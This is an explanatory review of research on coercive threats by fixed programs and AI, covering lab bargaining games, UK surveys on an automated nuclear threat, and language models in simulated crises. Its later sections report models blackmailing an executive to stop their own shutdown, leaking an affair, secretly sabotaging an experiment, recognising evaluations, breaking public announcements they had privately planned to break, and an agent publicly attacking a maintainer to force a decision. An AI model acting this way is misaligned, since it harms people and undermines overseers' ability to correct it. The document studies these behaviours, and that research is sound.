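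The generous program's low score also contributed to the result. It earned 2.26, well below the possible 3, because people who knew it was a program defected in about a third of the rounds, even though this lowered their own earnings. In the German experiment, the same program had earned 2.37 in just 60 rounds from students who didn't know it was a program. The two groups of students differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough. But other research has found that people cooperate less with machines than with people, a gap that *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) calls the machine penalty. Knowing that the opponent is a machine may make people less resentful of an extortionate program and less considerate towards a generous one.

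### A machine, or a rule that can't change?

People who are told that they face a fixed computer program learn three things, any of which could make them stop punishing it. The program has no feelings or intentions, so there is no one to be angry with. Its rule won't change, so refusing can't teach it to behave better. Presumably nobody will collect its points, so an unequal split makes no other person richer.

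Wang and colleagues found that people who knew about the program were more willing to cooperate just after it defected. This fits all three explanations. The experiment does not show whether a person using a fixed strategy would have had the same effect. The students in the other groups heard that their opponent was fixed, but they could easily have taken this to mean that they would face the same opponent throughout.

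An experiment could separate the explanations by telling people that another participant has chosen the rule, can no longer change it, and will keep the winnings. If people gave in as readily as they did to the computer, the fixed rule would explain their behavior. If they went on defecting, resentment or who gets the money would matter more. This design is also closer to real extortion. A ransomware program may have no intentions, but a gang chose to use it and will receive the payment.

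One experiment comes fairly close. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, used a related game in which only one of the two players can extort the other. That player gets 4 if both cooperate. He can get more by defecting in some rounds, as long as he cooperates in over a quarter of them, because his partner then still does better by cooperating.

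To extort successfully, a player needs his partners to see how often he cooperates. Partners who see only his last move can't tell an occasional defection from the start of constant defection, and they can't punish him for gradually cooperating less. None of the 27 players in the extorting role averaged more than 4 when partners saw only their last move, compared with 10 of 29 when partners saw how often they had cooperated in all earlier rounds.

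In another version, players in the extorting role began by choosing a probability of cooperating, which a computer then applied throughout the game. When partners could respond to that probability, 17 of the 29 players in the extorting role extorted more than 4, and the most popular choice was to cooperate 75% of the time. People were therefore willing to give in to a fixed rule that another person had chosen and would profit from, provided they could see it. The extortion was mild, though, with a median of 4.14. The partners had also written their responses in advance, which may have made them less likely to react in anger.

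People can also be stubborn without a machine if they are paid for it. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), pairs of students played 49 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In some pairs, one player was offered an extra €10 for finishing at least 10% ahead of the other. Ten of the 18 players with this incentive earned the bonus, and many of the winners played in a way that resembled extortion. Their partners often defected in response, but the extortioners still became less cooperative towards the end of the game.

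This stubbornness paid only because of the bonus. Excluding the bonus, the extortioners earned less than generous players in pairs where nobody could win one. Their partners were also reluctant to play with them again, rating the prospect 5.1 on a scale where 7 meant "not at all", while the partners of generous players gave an average of 2.0. A threatener who expects to deal with the same target repeatedly has to consider such reactions, but a ransomware gang usually doesn't have to.

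People who can bind themselves may also choose milder demands than a programmer would. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, the responders who committed to about half asked for less than proposers with the same financial incentives tried to keep in an ordinary ultimatum game. A person bound to a fixed rule might therefore provoke less resistance than the three-to-one program simply by demanding less.

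### Unfair offers from a computer

The ultimatum game removes the problem of learning, because the responder sees the whole offer before deciding whether to accept it or reject it, which leaves both sides with nothing. People reject offers of around 20% of the total about half the time.

Blount (1995), in *When social outcomes aren't fair*, compared offers from proposers who stood to gain with offers that a computer generated at random. Responders accepted unequal offers more often when the computer had generated them. This suggests that people who refuse a low offer are punishing the proposer's greed as well as objecting to the unequal result. But a random offer doesn't reflect anyone's greed, so the result may not apply to a program that someone designed to make money.

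Sanfey and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned the brains of 19 people as they each decided whether to accept offers to split $10. Ten offers supposedly came from people they had just met and ten from a computer, but the researchers had fixed all of them in advance. Both sets contained the same offers: five even splits, one that gave the responder $3, two that gave $2 and two that gave $1.

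Everyone accepted the even splits. People rejected the $1 and $2 offers significantly more often when they thought a person had made them. Low offers from a person also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with anger and disgust, than the same offers from a computer. Participants with more activity there rejected more of the low offers. The comparison uses only two offers of each size per source, but the effect on rejections seems well established. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* treats the lower rejection rate for computers' offers as a known feature of the game.

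The experiments don't always make clear who loses when a responder turns down a computer's offer. *Social reward and nonsocial reward processing across the adult lifespan* describes a design in which researchers tell participants that the computer's winnings will return to the laboratory's funds. A participant who accepts $1.60 out of $16 leaves $14.40 with the laboratory, and refusing wouldn't take anything from another participant. That makes it easier to accept a low offer without feeling exploited, whereas a firm that pays a ransom through a chatbot knows that the money will go to criminals.

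People's reactions may also depend on how human the program seems. de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale cite evidence that people cooperate less with an agent that seems unable to plan or unable to feel, and they varied people's beliefs about both abilities in an ultimatum game. The programs in the extortion experiments could only cooperate or defect, and Sanfey's computer appeared only as a picture next to an offer.

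A language model can argue, apologise and explain its price. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* studies how people cooperate with language models, partly because these models can hold a conversation and have absorbed ideas of trust and fairness from human writing. Its main result is that agents that are fair, but not perfectly so, can overcome people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with each other. If a talking agent can restore that cooperation, it might also restore the resentment people feel towards a human extortionist. A gang's chatbot that sounded like a person could then meet more resistance than a bare payment page demanding the same price, even if the targeted firm knew it was a program. As far as these studies show, nobody has yet repeated the 500-round extortion experiment with a language model in place of the program.

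### Bargaining through a delegate

Extortion through a program is also a form of delegation, because someone sets up the program and collects the money. Experiments with human delegates suggest that a greedy principal can benefit from using an intermediary even when everyone knows about the arrangement.

*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) studied an ultimatum game in which proposers could make their offers through a delegate. The proposers' share rose both when delegation was required and when it was optional. The delegate gave them no power to commit, so the usual theory of commitment doesn't explain the gain. The proposers also openly paid their delegates to make unfair offers, so responders could see that the proposers were responsible. Perhaps responders were reluctant to punish the delegate along with the proposer. If so, the advantage might not extend to using a program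 as the delegate, since a program loses nothing when the responder refuses. But delegating itself seems profitable, which gives proposers a motive to claim falsely that they delegated, as in *Lying about Delegation*.

Responders, by contrast, got a smaller share when they used a delegate whose instructions the proposer couldn't observe, because proposers expected the delegate to accept tougher offers. A firm that lets software negotiate with a gang could have the same problem. Unless the gang can see that the software will refuse, it may assume that the software is more likely to give in than the firm's managers.

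Human delegates also respond to limits differently from a program. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* reports an experiment in which proposers set upper or lower bounds on what an intermediary could offer. Once the researchers accounted for the offers that the bounds ruled out, the bounds influenced intermediaries about as much as a non-binding statement of what the proposer wanted. Intermediaries apparently treat a limit as a hint about the proposer's wishes and then use their own judgment. A simple program with a floor of $500,000 would apply the floor without inferring anything more from it, though a language model might treat it as a hint.

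Programming an agent can also change what its principal asks for. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People’s Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four studies comparing people who acted through an agent with people who dealt with others directly. Those who used an agent made fairer decisions in both ultimatum and negotiation tasks. One might have expected the opposite, since human delegates helped proposers take more.

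One possible reason is that people who write instructions in advance must consider what is acceptable in general, instead of reacting to one offer. In these games, fairness usually includes rejecting lopsided offers as well as not making them. A firm that set its software's refusal rule before any attack might therefore choose a stricter rule than its managers would follow once their files were locked and a timer was running. However, the participants in these studies were dividing small gains and faced no losses if they held out.

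## Survey experiments on automated nuclear threats

The stakes of nuclear threats are vastly higher than the few euros that students risked in those laboratory games. No government is known to have threatened another with an automated launch, so researchers have asked people how they would react to such a threat. The closest real system is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which had a different purpose.

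### What Perimeter did

The Soviet Union built Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993) describes how it worked, drawing on interviews with Russians who designed and operated it. In a crisis, the general staff would send a radio bunker near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles. If instruments there then detected a break in communications with the general staff and nuclear explosions nearby, the system would assemble a launch order and send it to special rockets. These would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour and transmit the order to the nuclear missiles, bypassing the local crews.

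Accounts differ on how much the people in the bunker could decide. Blair mentions only a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures". Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, the published version of *Out of the Loop*, write that when the link to the leadership failed, the system passed launch authority to a lower-level official in the bunker. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, says three duty officers were there when the system came online in 1985. If Schwartz and Horowitz are right, Perimeter automated the transfer of launch authority, but a person still had to order the launch, unlike with the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which goes off by itself and can't be stopped.

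Perimeter shares one flaw with the film's machine, which the Soviet leadership has built but not yet announced. An attacker can't take account of a system it doesn't know about, so while Perimeter was secret it could ensure retaliation but couldn't add to deterrence. When the Soviet Union tested Perimeter in November 1984, American intelligence tracked the missiles, but the test seemed unremarkable. Blair's article appeared almost two years after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

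It also solved a different problem from the one coercion raises. Few people doubted that Soviet leaders would want to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but they might not have lived to give the order. A state that threatens to use nuclear weapons first is plainly able to launch, but its target has good reason to think it won't, because the target or its allies could strike back.

### Three versions of a threat over Estonia

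Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation helps with that second difficulty. Their respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain has promised to help defend it. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and the war in Ukraine ended in 2025.

Schwartz and Horowitz wrote three versions of a threat by Putin. In the ambiguous version, he warns NATO not to launch missiles or send strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, and does not mention nuclear weapons. In the explicit version with human control, he says that if NATO does either, Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe, but he would make the final decision himself. In the automated version, he makes the same threat and announces that Russia's AI systems will launch the weapon if its early-warning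 systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft, so a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision.

All respondents read the ambiguous version first. Members of the public then read one of the explicit versions, while Members of Parliament read both, in random order. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support Britain helping to cross it. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use one by mistake even if NATO did not cross it.

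For the second and third studies, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real automated system might well have an override. The change made the two explicit versions more alike.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 UK adults | about 1,060 UK adults | 117 MPs |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
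| Says who makes the final decision | yes | no | no |
| Effect of automation on perceived chance of nuclear use | up 12.3 points | up | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant |
| Effect on willingness to defy the threat | down | not significant | down about 9 points |
| Effect on perceived chance of an accident | up over 13 points | up | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |

### What automation changed

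In Study 1, making the threat explicit had a large effect, separate from any effect of automation. After the ambiguous threat, 35% of respondents thought Russia was more likely than not to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit threat, automated or not. Support for crossing the line was 54% after the ambiguous threat and 45% after an explicit one.

Automation raised the average perceived chance of nuclear use by another 12.3 points. It also increased the share of respondents strongly opposed to crossing the line, from 10.9% when Putin would decide to 20% when the computer was in charge. Still, between 42% and 47% were willing to defy the explicit threats, depending on the version.

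The softer wording of Study 2 doesn't seem to have weakened the effect on credibility. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports an effect of over 13 points in a sample of more than 1,000 members of the public, apparently the Study 2 sample. The effect on willingness to defy the threat was in the same direction as before but no longer statistically significant, so greater credibility did not reliably make people more willing to give in.

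Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected an automated threat to provoke more hostility than one under human control, which would have been a disadvantage for Russia. In Study 1, automation did not significantly increase the public's sense of threat, support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament. They suggest that any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed these attitudes close to their limits.

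### How far the design supports these results

In both explicit versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on, so respondents didn't have to wonder whether he was lying. Real governments would rarely have such confirmation. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a state is unlikely to share its launch system's source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it, and that states have a reason to falsely claim automation if it helps with coercion.

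They reply that a target doesn't need to be certain the system is real. A government could run a demonstration, stake its reputation on a public statement or wait for foreign spies to learn of the system. Some regimes, such as an autocracy known to distrust its own officers, would be easier to believe. That seems right, but doubt would still shrink the effect. If a target thought there was an even chance that the system was real, and otherwise judged the threat as if Putin were in control, the 12.3-point effect would fall to about 6 points.

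Besides changing who decides, the automated version adds a public announcement by Putin and a further step that the intelligence agencies confirm. Some of the extra credibility may come from these signs of determination. An experiment could test this by having Putin announce some other costly preparation in the version with human control.

The answers are also hypothetical, but the comparison between versions is more trustworthy than the overall level of support for defying Russia, because both groups answered under the same artificial conditions.

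### Why MPs gave way to a threat they found no more credible

The MPs' answers are harder to interpret. They thought nuclear use was about equally likely whether Putin or a computer was in charge, but the share who would support crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower with the computer in charge.

If automation didn't change how likely a strike seemed, something else must have moved these MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations.

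One possible explanation is that MPs were less sure of their estimates for the computer, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with it in a crisis. Suppose an MP puts the chance of a strike at 39% if Putin decides, but thinks it is equally likely to be 9% or 69% if the computer does. The average is still 39%, so an MP who cares only about the average would treat the two threats alike, while one who gives extra weight to the worse possibility would back down only from the computer.

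Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because being wrong could mean an infinite loss. But a 39% chance of nuclear use is already a terrible risk when Putin is in control, so by the same reasoning MPs should back down from both threats. The additional uncertainty has to explain the difference.

The other explanation is that automation gives politicians an excuse. An MP could tell voters that nobody had faced such a machine before, which would make backing down less embarrassing. Because complying would then do the MP less harm, it would also lower the critical risk above which the MP would back down. Even a small reduction could change the decision. An MP with a critical risk of 42% would defy a threat that seemed 39% likely to be carried out. If the excuse reduced the harm from complying by a tenth, the critical risk would fall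 to about 38%, and the same MP would comply.

The study can't distinguish between the two explanations. YouGov, which ran the survey of MPs, limited the number of questions, and the three outcomes Schwartz and Horowitz chose did not include how sure MPs were or how they would defend their choice. Study 1 slightly favors the uncertainty explanation. Greater credibility accounted for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on the public's willingness to defy the threat, so something else seems to have influenced ordinary citizens too, even though they had no voters to answer to.

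The nine-percentage-point difference, about ten or eleven of the 117 MPs, could also be due to chance. It comes from splitting answers on a seven-point scale into support for crossing the line and everything else. On the full scale, the average moved by only 0.18 of a point. In their preprint, Schwartz and Horowitz report a p-value of about 0.04 for this smaller difference and describe their tests as checking whether differences are greater than zero. If that means the tests were one-sided, the usual two-sided p-value would be about 0.08, which many researchers would not count as significant.

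MPs who read both versions could also see what the researchers were comparing, and might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Schwartz and Horowitz cite other research that found little sign of this in surveys, and that found that showing respondents both versions gives similar results with more precision. The MPs' answers also suggest that they weren't doing this, because respondents trying to please the researchers would presumably have called the automated threat more credible as well.

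### The fear of an accident

Automating a nuclear launch is risky for the threatener. If the system fires by mistake, Russia loses whatever it hoped to gain and may suffer retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz also think automation could help the threatener, because a target that fears an accidental launch may back down, much as in Schelling's example of the climbers at the cliff edge.

The survey results make that benefit doubtful. Complying is useful to a target only if it lowers the chance of harm. In Study 1, automation raised the perceived chance of a strike after defiance by 12.3 points, but it raised the perceived chance of an accidental strike without any defiance by slightly more. So, on average, backing down would have protected people no better against the computer than against Putin. The MPs' estimates give a similar result. Backing down would have reduced the chance of a strike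 by 12.2 points with Putin in control (38.5 minus 26.3) and by 10.9 points with the computer in control. (These are averages, and respondents may have had different periods in mind when they answered the two questions.)

A shared danger can frighten an opponent into giving in if doing so ends the danger, as when two climbers can then step back from a cliff edge. Russia's automated system would stay on even if NATO stayed out of Estonia, unless Russia chose to switch it off. The risk of an accident would therefore put pressure on NATO only if NATO expected Russia to switch the system off afterward, and respondents had no information about whether Russia would do so.

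### Arguments over automating retaliation

The best-known argument for automation concerns retaliation, as with Perimeter. Hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could leave leaders very little time to respond to an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2019 article by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin arguing that the United States might therefore need an automated, AI-based response system. An enemy would have less reason to try to kill the leadership if doing so couldn't prevent retaliation.

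Such a system might also make leaders less hasty, since they wouldn't have to launch on the first warning for fear of losing the chance to retaliate. Perimeter doesn't seem to have had this effect, because the Soviet Union also adopted a policy of launching on warning (Blair 2014).

States can ensure retaliation without automation. According to Blair, American presidents gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch, but Soviet leaders rejected this approach because they were used to central control. A state can also build forces that would survive a first strike, which Schwartz and Horowitz consider the surest protection. The need for automation therefore varies between countries. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* includes an argument that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States doesn't.

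The main argument against automation is that warning systems make mistakes that people have caught. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported an American strike that wasn't happening. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a computer error and didn't pass it on. *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes how officers at several American command centres had two sets of displays, one showing data directly from some of the sensors and one showing the central command's analysis, so they could notice when the two disagreed. Engineers could program a similar comparison, but only for the kinds of error they had thought of.

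The danger of an automated system depends heavily on its trigger. According to Blair, Perimeter needed a crisis order from the general staff, a break in communications and nuclear explosions, so Petrov's false alarm would not have set it off. The think tank RAND nevertheless treats a false indication of attack from Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear conflict. The system in the Estonia scenario would launch as soon as it detected a missile or a strike aircraft, which are much easier to misidentify. Coercion requires that kind of trigger because the threatener wants to prevent something far less serious than a nuclear attack.

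Machine learning adds further problems. There is almost no data from real nuclear wars to train a system on. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but fed it mostly information that confirmed existing suspicions. Schwartz and Horowitz say this contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise in 1983.

Keeping a person in charge does not remove these risks. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress may trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment, and that AI gives them less time to use that judgment.

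### What governments have promised

Schwartz and Horowitz write that the United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but that Russia has not. China made its commitment in November 2024, in a joint position with the United States that War on the Rocks calls a valuable first step.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The reported agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control". Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

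None of this is binding. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. (Horowitz directs Perry World House, so this isn't an independent view.) New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

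Governments haven't settled what human control means either. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about national positions or key terms. The definition matters for a system like Perimeter, which might satisfy a pledge of human control if an official in the bunker could refuse to launch, but probably wouldn't if the team only carried out mechanical procedures.

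Schwartz and Horowitz want more nuclear powers to sign a binding ban on automated launch and write it into their own laws. They concede that compliance might be impossible to verify. This is a serious problem if a state wants a secret system for retaliation, but less so for coercion, because a state that automates its weapons to frighten an opponent has to tell the opponent. It would be breaking the ban publicly, and would face much the same diplomatic consequences even if it were bluffing.

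## Experiments with language models as threateners

The AI system in the Estonia scenario launches a weapon whenever its sensors detect a missile or a strike aircraft. A language model in the same position would decide each time whether to launch, and might not. The British adults who found the automated threat more credible were judging a hypothetical machine. Other researchers have put real language models in situations where they can make threats, and compared what the models announce with what they do.

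### A nuclear crisis played by language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Newer models have since superseded all three.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. It picked the action from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000, with a limited nuclear strike at 450, but the models saw only descriptions of the options. Both sides moved at once, so a model learned of a threat only on the following turn, when it also saw the opponent's action.

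The simulation also included accidents at the nuclear level, which began with announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Whenever a model chose an action at that level, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with a more aggressive one. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

### What followed the threats

Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y." The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%).

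GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, Claude made 34, and Gemini made the remaining ten. GPT-5.2 made almost one threat per turn over roughly 280 turns, while Claude made one every five or six turns. Their success rates were nearly the same, at 27% for GPT-5.2 and 29% for Claude.

The 27% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. Opponents also de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions, so the threats may have added very little. But the figure also leaves out deterrent threats that succeed. If a model threatens to retaliate against any further advance and the opponent stays where it is, the threat has worked, but Payne's measure counts it as a failure.

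The rules also discouraged compliance. The side with the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that backed down alone lost territory. Nothing required the threatener to stop once the other side complied. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. Payne finds this alarming, but the scoring gave the models little reason to concede. The rules also discounted threats against cities until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, so they partly produced Payne's finding that threats needed action behind them.

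GPT-5.2 and Claude differed more in how opponents judged them. Each model could see what its opponent had announced and done over the last five turns, with a note of whether the two matched. In one game, Claude concluded from this record that GPT-5.2 was one of the "systematic bluffers", because it had twice signalled nuclear moves and then chosen milder ones. (The simulation supplied the comparison and asked for a judgement of credibility every turn, so we can't tell whether the models would have kept such a record unprompted.)

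Claude's signals were reliable only at low stakes. Its actions matched them 84% of the time below a score of 200, but went beyond them 70% of the time between 200 and 500. Its opponents had this information but didn't adapt to it.

Payne also concludes that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict, because two copies of Claude that found each other credible used nuclear threats early and finished their game in seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and their game lasted the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. With only one game per pairing, the difference between the models seems to explain these results better than credibility does.

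### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

In nine of the games, the models knew only that play would last at most 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

Excluding its game against itself, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Its moves changed much more clearly than its results. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline to 900 (beyond a threat to destroy cities) with one.

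In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but chose a conventional assault. Its opponent, Gemini, predicted that it was bluffing. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 signalled and chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident escalated to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached that level one other time, also by accident, and only Gemini chose it deliberately.

Payne describes GPT-5.2 as having "weaponized" its reputation for restraint, but accepts that this may not have been intentional. The model's explanations suggest a simpler pattern of avoiding escalation unless the alternative was defeat, which could lead it to wait until the end of a game to escalate without any plan to deceive. On the last turn of another game, for example, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

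This pattern is bad for coercion. Suppose a model repeats a threat on each of 15 turns and carries it out only on the last. A target that judges by past behavior will have seen 14 empty threats, so it will refuse again and suffer the harm. The threatener can surprise the target but doesn't get compliance. A target that knew about the effect of deadlines could ignore the first 14 threats and give in to the last. Ransomware negotiators who have seen many timers run out harmlessly could wrongly assume that such an agent's final threat is empty too.

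The deadline itself may not have caused the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also described higher stakes, such as the destruction of the regime, and one stated that success required nuclear action. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

### Announcements that agents had already planned to break

In Payne's simulation, when a model's action contradicted its earlier statement, the cause could have been deception or a change of plan. Shi and colleagues can better distinguish the two because their agents wrote down a private plan before making a public announcement. The study tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

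Averaged over the six games and three models, agents grouped with others running the same model broke 49% of their announcements. About 79% of those breaks already appeared in the agent's private plan, with shares of 93% for Llama, 74% for Claude and 65% for GPT-5.2. In the remaining cases, the agent seems to have changed its choice after hearing from the others. For GPT-5.2, this was clearest in the game where somebody has to volunteer to bear a cost. Only 4.5% of its breaks in that game appeared in its plans. The plans are text the model generated, so they may not reflect what produced the decision.

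An agent can break its word without hurting the others. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each does best by ordering the expensive dish, but all five would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. Llama agents broke their word in 98% of cases, almost always by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. Their announcements resembled threats that nobody carries out, and the agents earned close to the highest payoff that all five could receive equally.

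Announcements were least reliable at the start. Agents broke 70% of them in the first round and 44% in the tenth. Claude broke every announcement in its first round of the restaurant game and only 6% in its second. This matters for extortion because a ransomware victim usually deals with a gang's agent only once and has no earlier rounds to learn from.

### When two models read an announcement differently

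Shi and colleagues also mixed models in the restaurant game. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, and the others then ordered the expensive one. Llama did slightly worse when it announced last, after hearing the others.

The pattern depended on the mix of agents, and Llama did not always lose by being trusting. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 more per round than the others. The gaps were also much smaller in several of the other games.

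Claude and GPT-5.2 earned equal amounts when they played each other. In the first round, both usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, both were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it, so they had become more honest but no more cooperative. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5. A threatener can earn the same kind of trust by reliably carrying out the harm it threatens.

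None of these announcements was a threat, and *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence of how models respond to threats. But the same mismatch could occur between a threatener's agent and a target's agent if the demand is lower than the threatened harm.

| | Target's agent treats the threat as binding | Target's agent treats it as cheap talk |
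|---|---|---|
| Threatener's agent means it | target pays and avoids the harm | target refuses and suffers the harm |
| Threatener's agent is bluffing | target pays to avoid nothing | target refuses and nothing happens |

Harm occurs when an agent that carries out its threats meets one that expects bluffs. Making agents more honest would not be enough to prevent this, because the target's agent must also expect the threatener's agent to be honest. Two companies could each test their agents thoroughly against copies of the same model and never encounter this mismatch.

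### The blackmail tests of 2025

Payne's instructions put models in a confrontation where threats are normal. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested whether models would resort to coercion when nobody had asked for it. In the test, an AI agent that handles email at a fictional company reads that an executive is having an affair and will shut the agent down at 5 p.m. that day. In one run, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair to the executive's colleagues and others unless he cancelled the shutdown.

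Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each of 16 models. In the main version, the agent had instructions to promote American interests, which conflicted with the company's new direction. In another version, the agent had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same priorities.

| Model | Blackmail rate with a conflict of goals | Blackmail rate with replacement alone |
|---|---|---|
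| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

These rates don't show how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Anthropic repeatedly rewrote the scenario to make its own models misbehave, and closed off alternatives to blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody above him could be reached in time. When Anthropic removed both the shutdown and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Anthropic also knew of no such case outside its tests.

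The test measured whether a model would send the threat, but not what it would do if the executive refused. The agent couldn't send anything once he had wiped it, so it could carry out the threat only by scheduling the emails in advance or sending them in the last minutes before the wipe. By then, exposing him probably wouldn't have saved it, because the scenario implied that his likely successors agreed with him. The agent's promise to stay silent if he complied was also weak, since it would still have the emails and could use them again.

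In a few runs, models revealed the affair without first making a demand. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once wrote to the executive's wife about it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once told the whole company. Both were trying to disrupt the shutdown, but neither gave the executive a chance to prevent the disclosure by complying.

### What newer models do

All 16 of those models are now out of date. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the behaviour to a gap in training. Anthropic had trained Claude 4 to behave well mostly in conversations, and very little in settings where it could use tools such as email. In the blackmail scenario, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from stories about AI and continued the story.

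Training on examples of good behaviour in very similar scenarios cut the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues got a similar improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

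A low score on the blackmail test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed after Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Models also learned to recognise the test. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it was being evaluated (quoted in Willison, 2025).

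Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for other kinds of misbehaviour in models including Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. Most other models showed no secret sabotage, though many interfered openly. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures, so these numbers aren't estimates of how often such failures happen in practice.

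In a real incident, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This is closer to compellence than to an ordinary threat, because the harm came before he had any chance to comply. The harm also couldn't be undone, so giving in would have gained him little.

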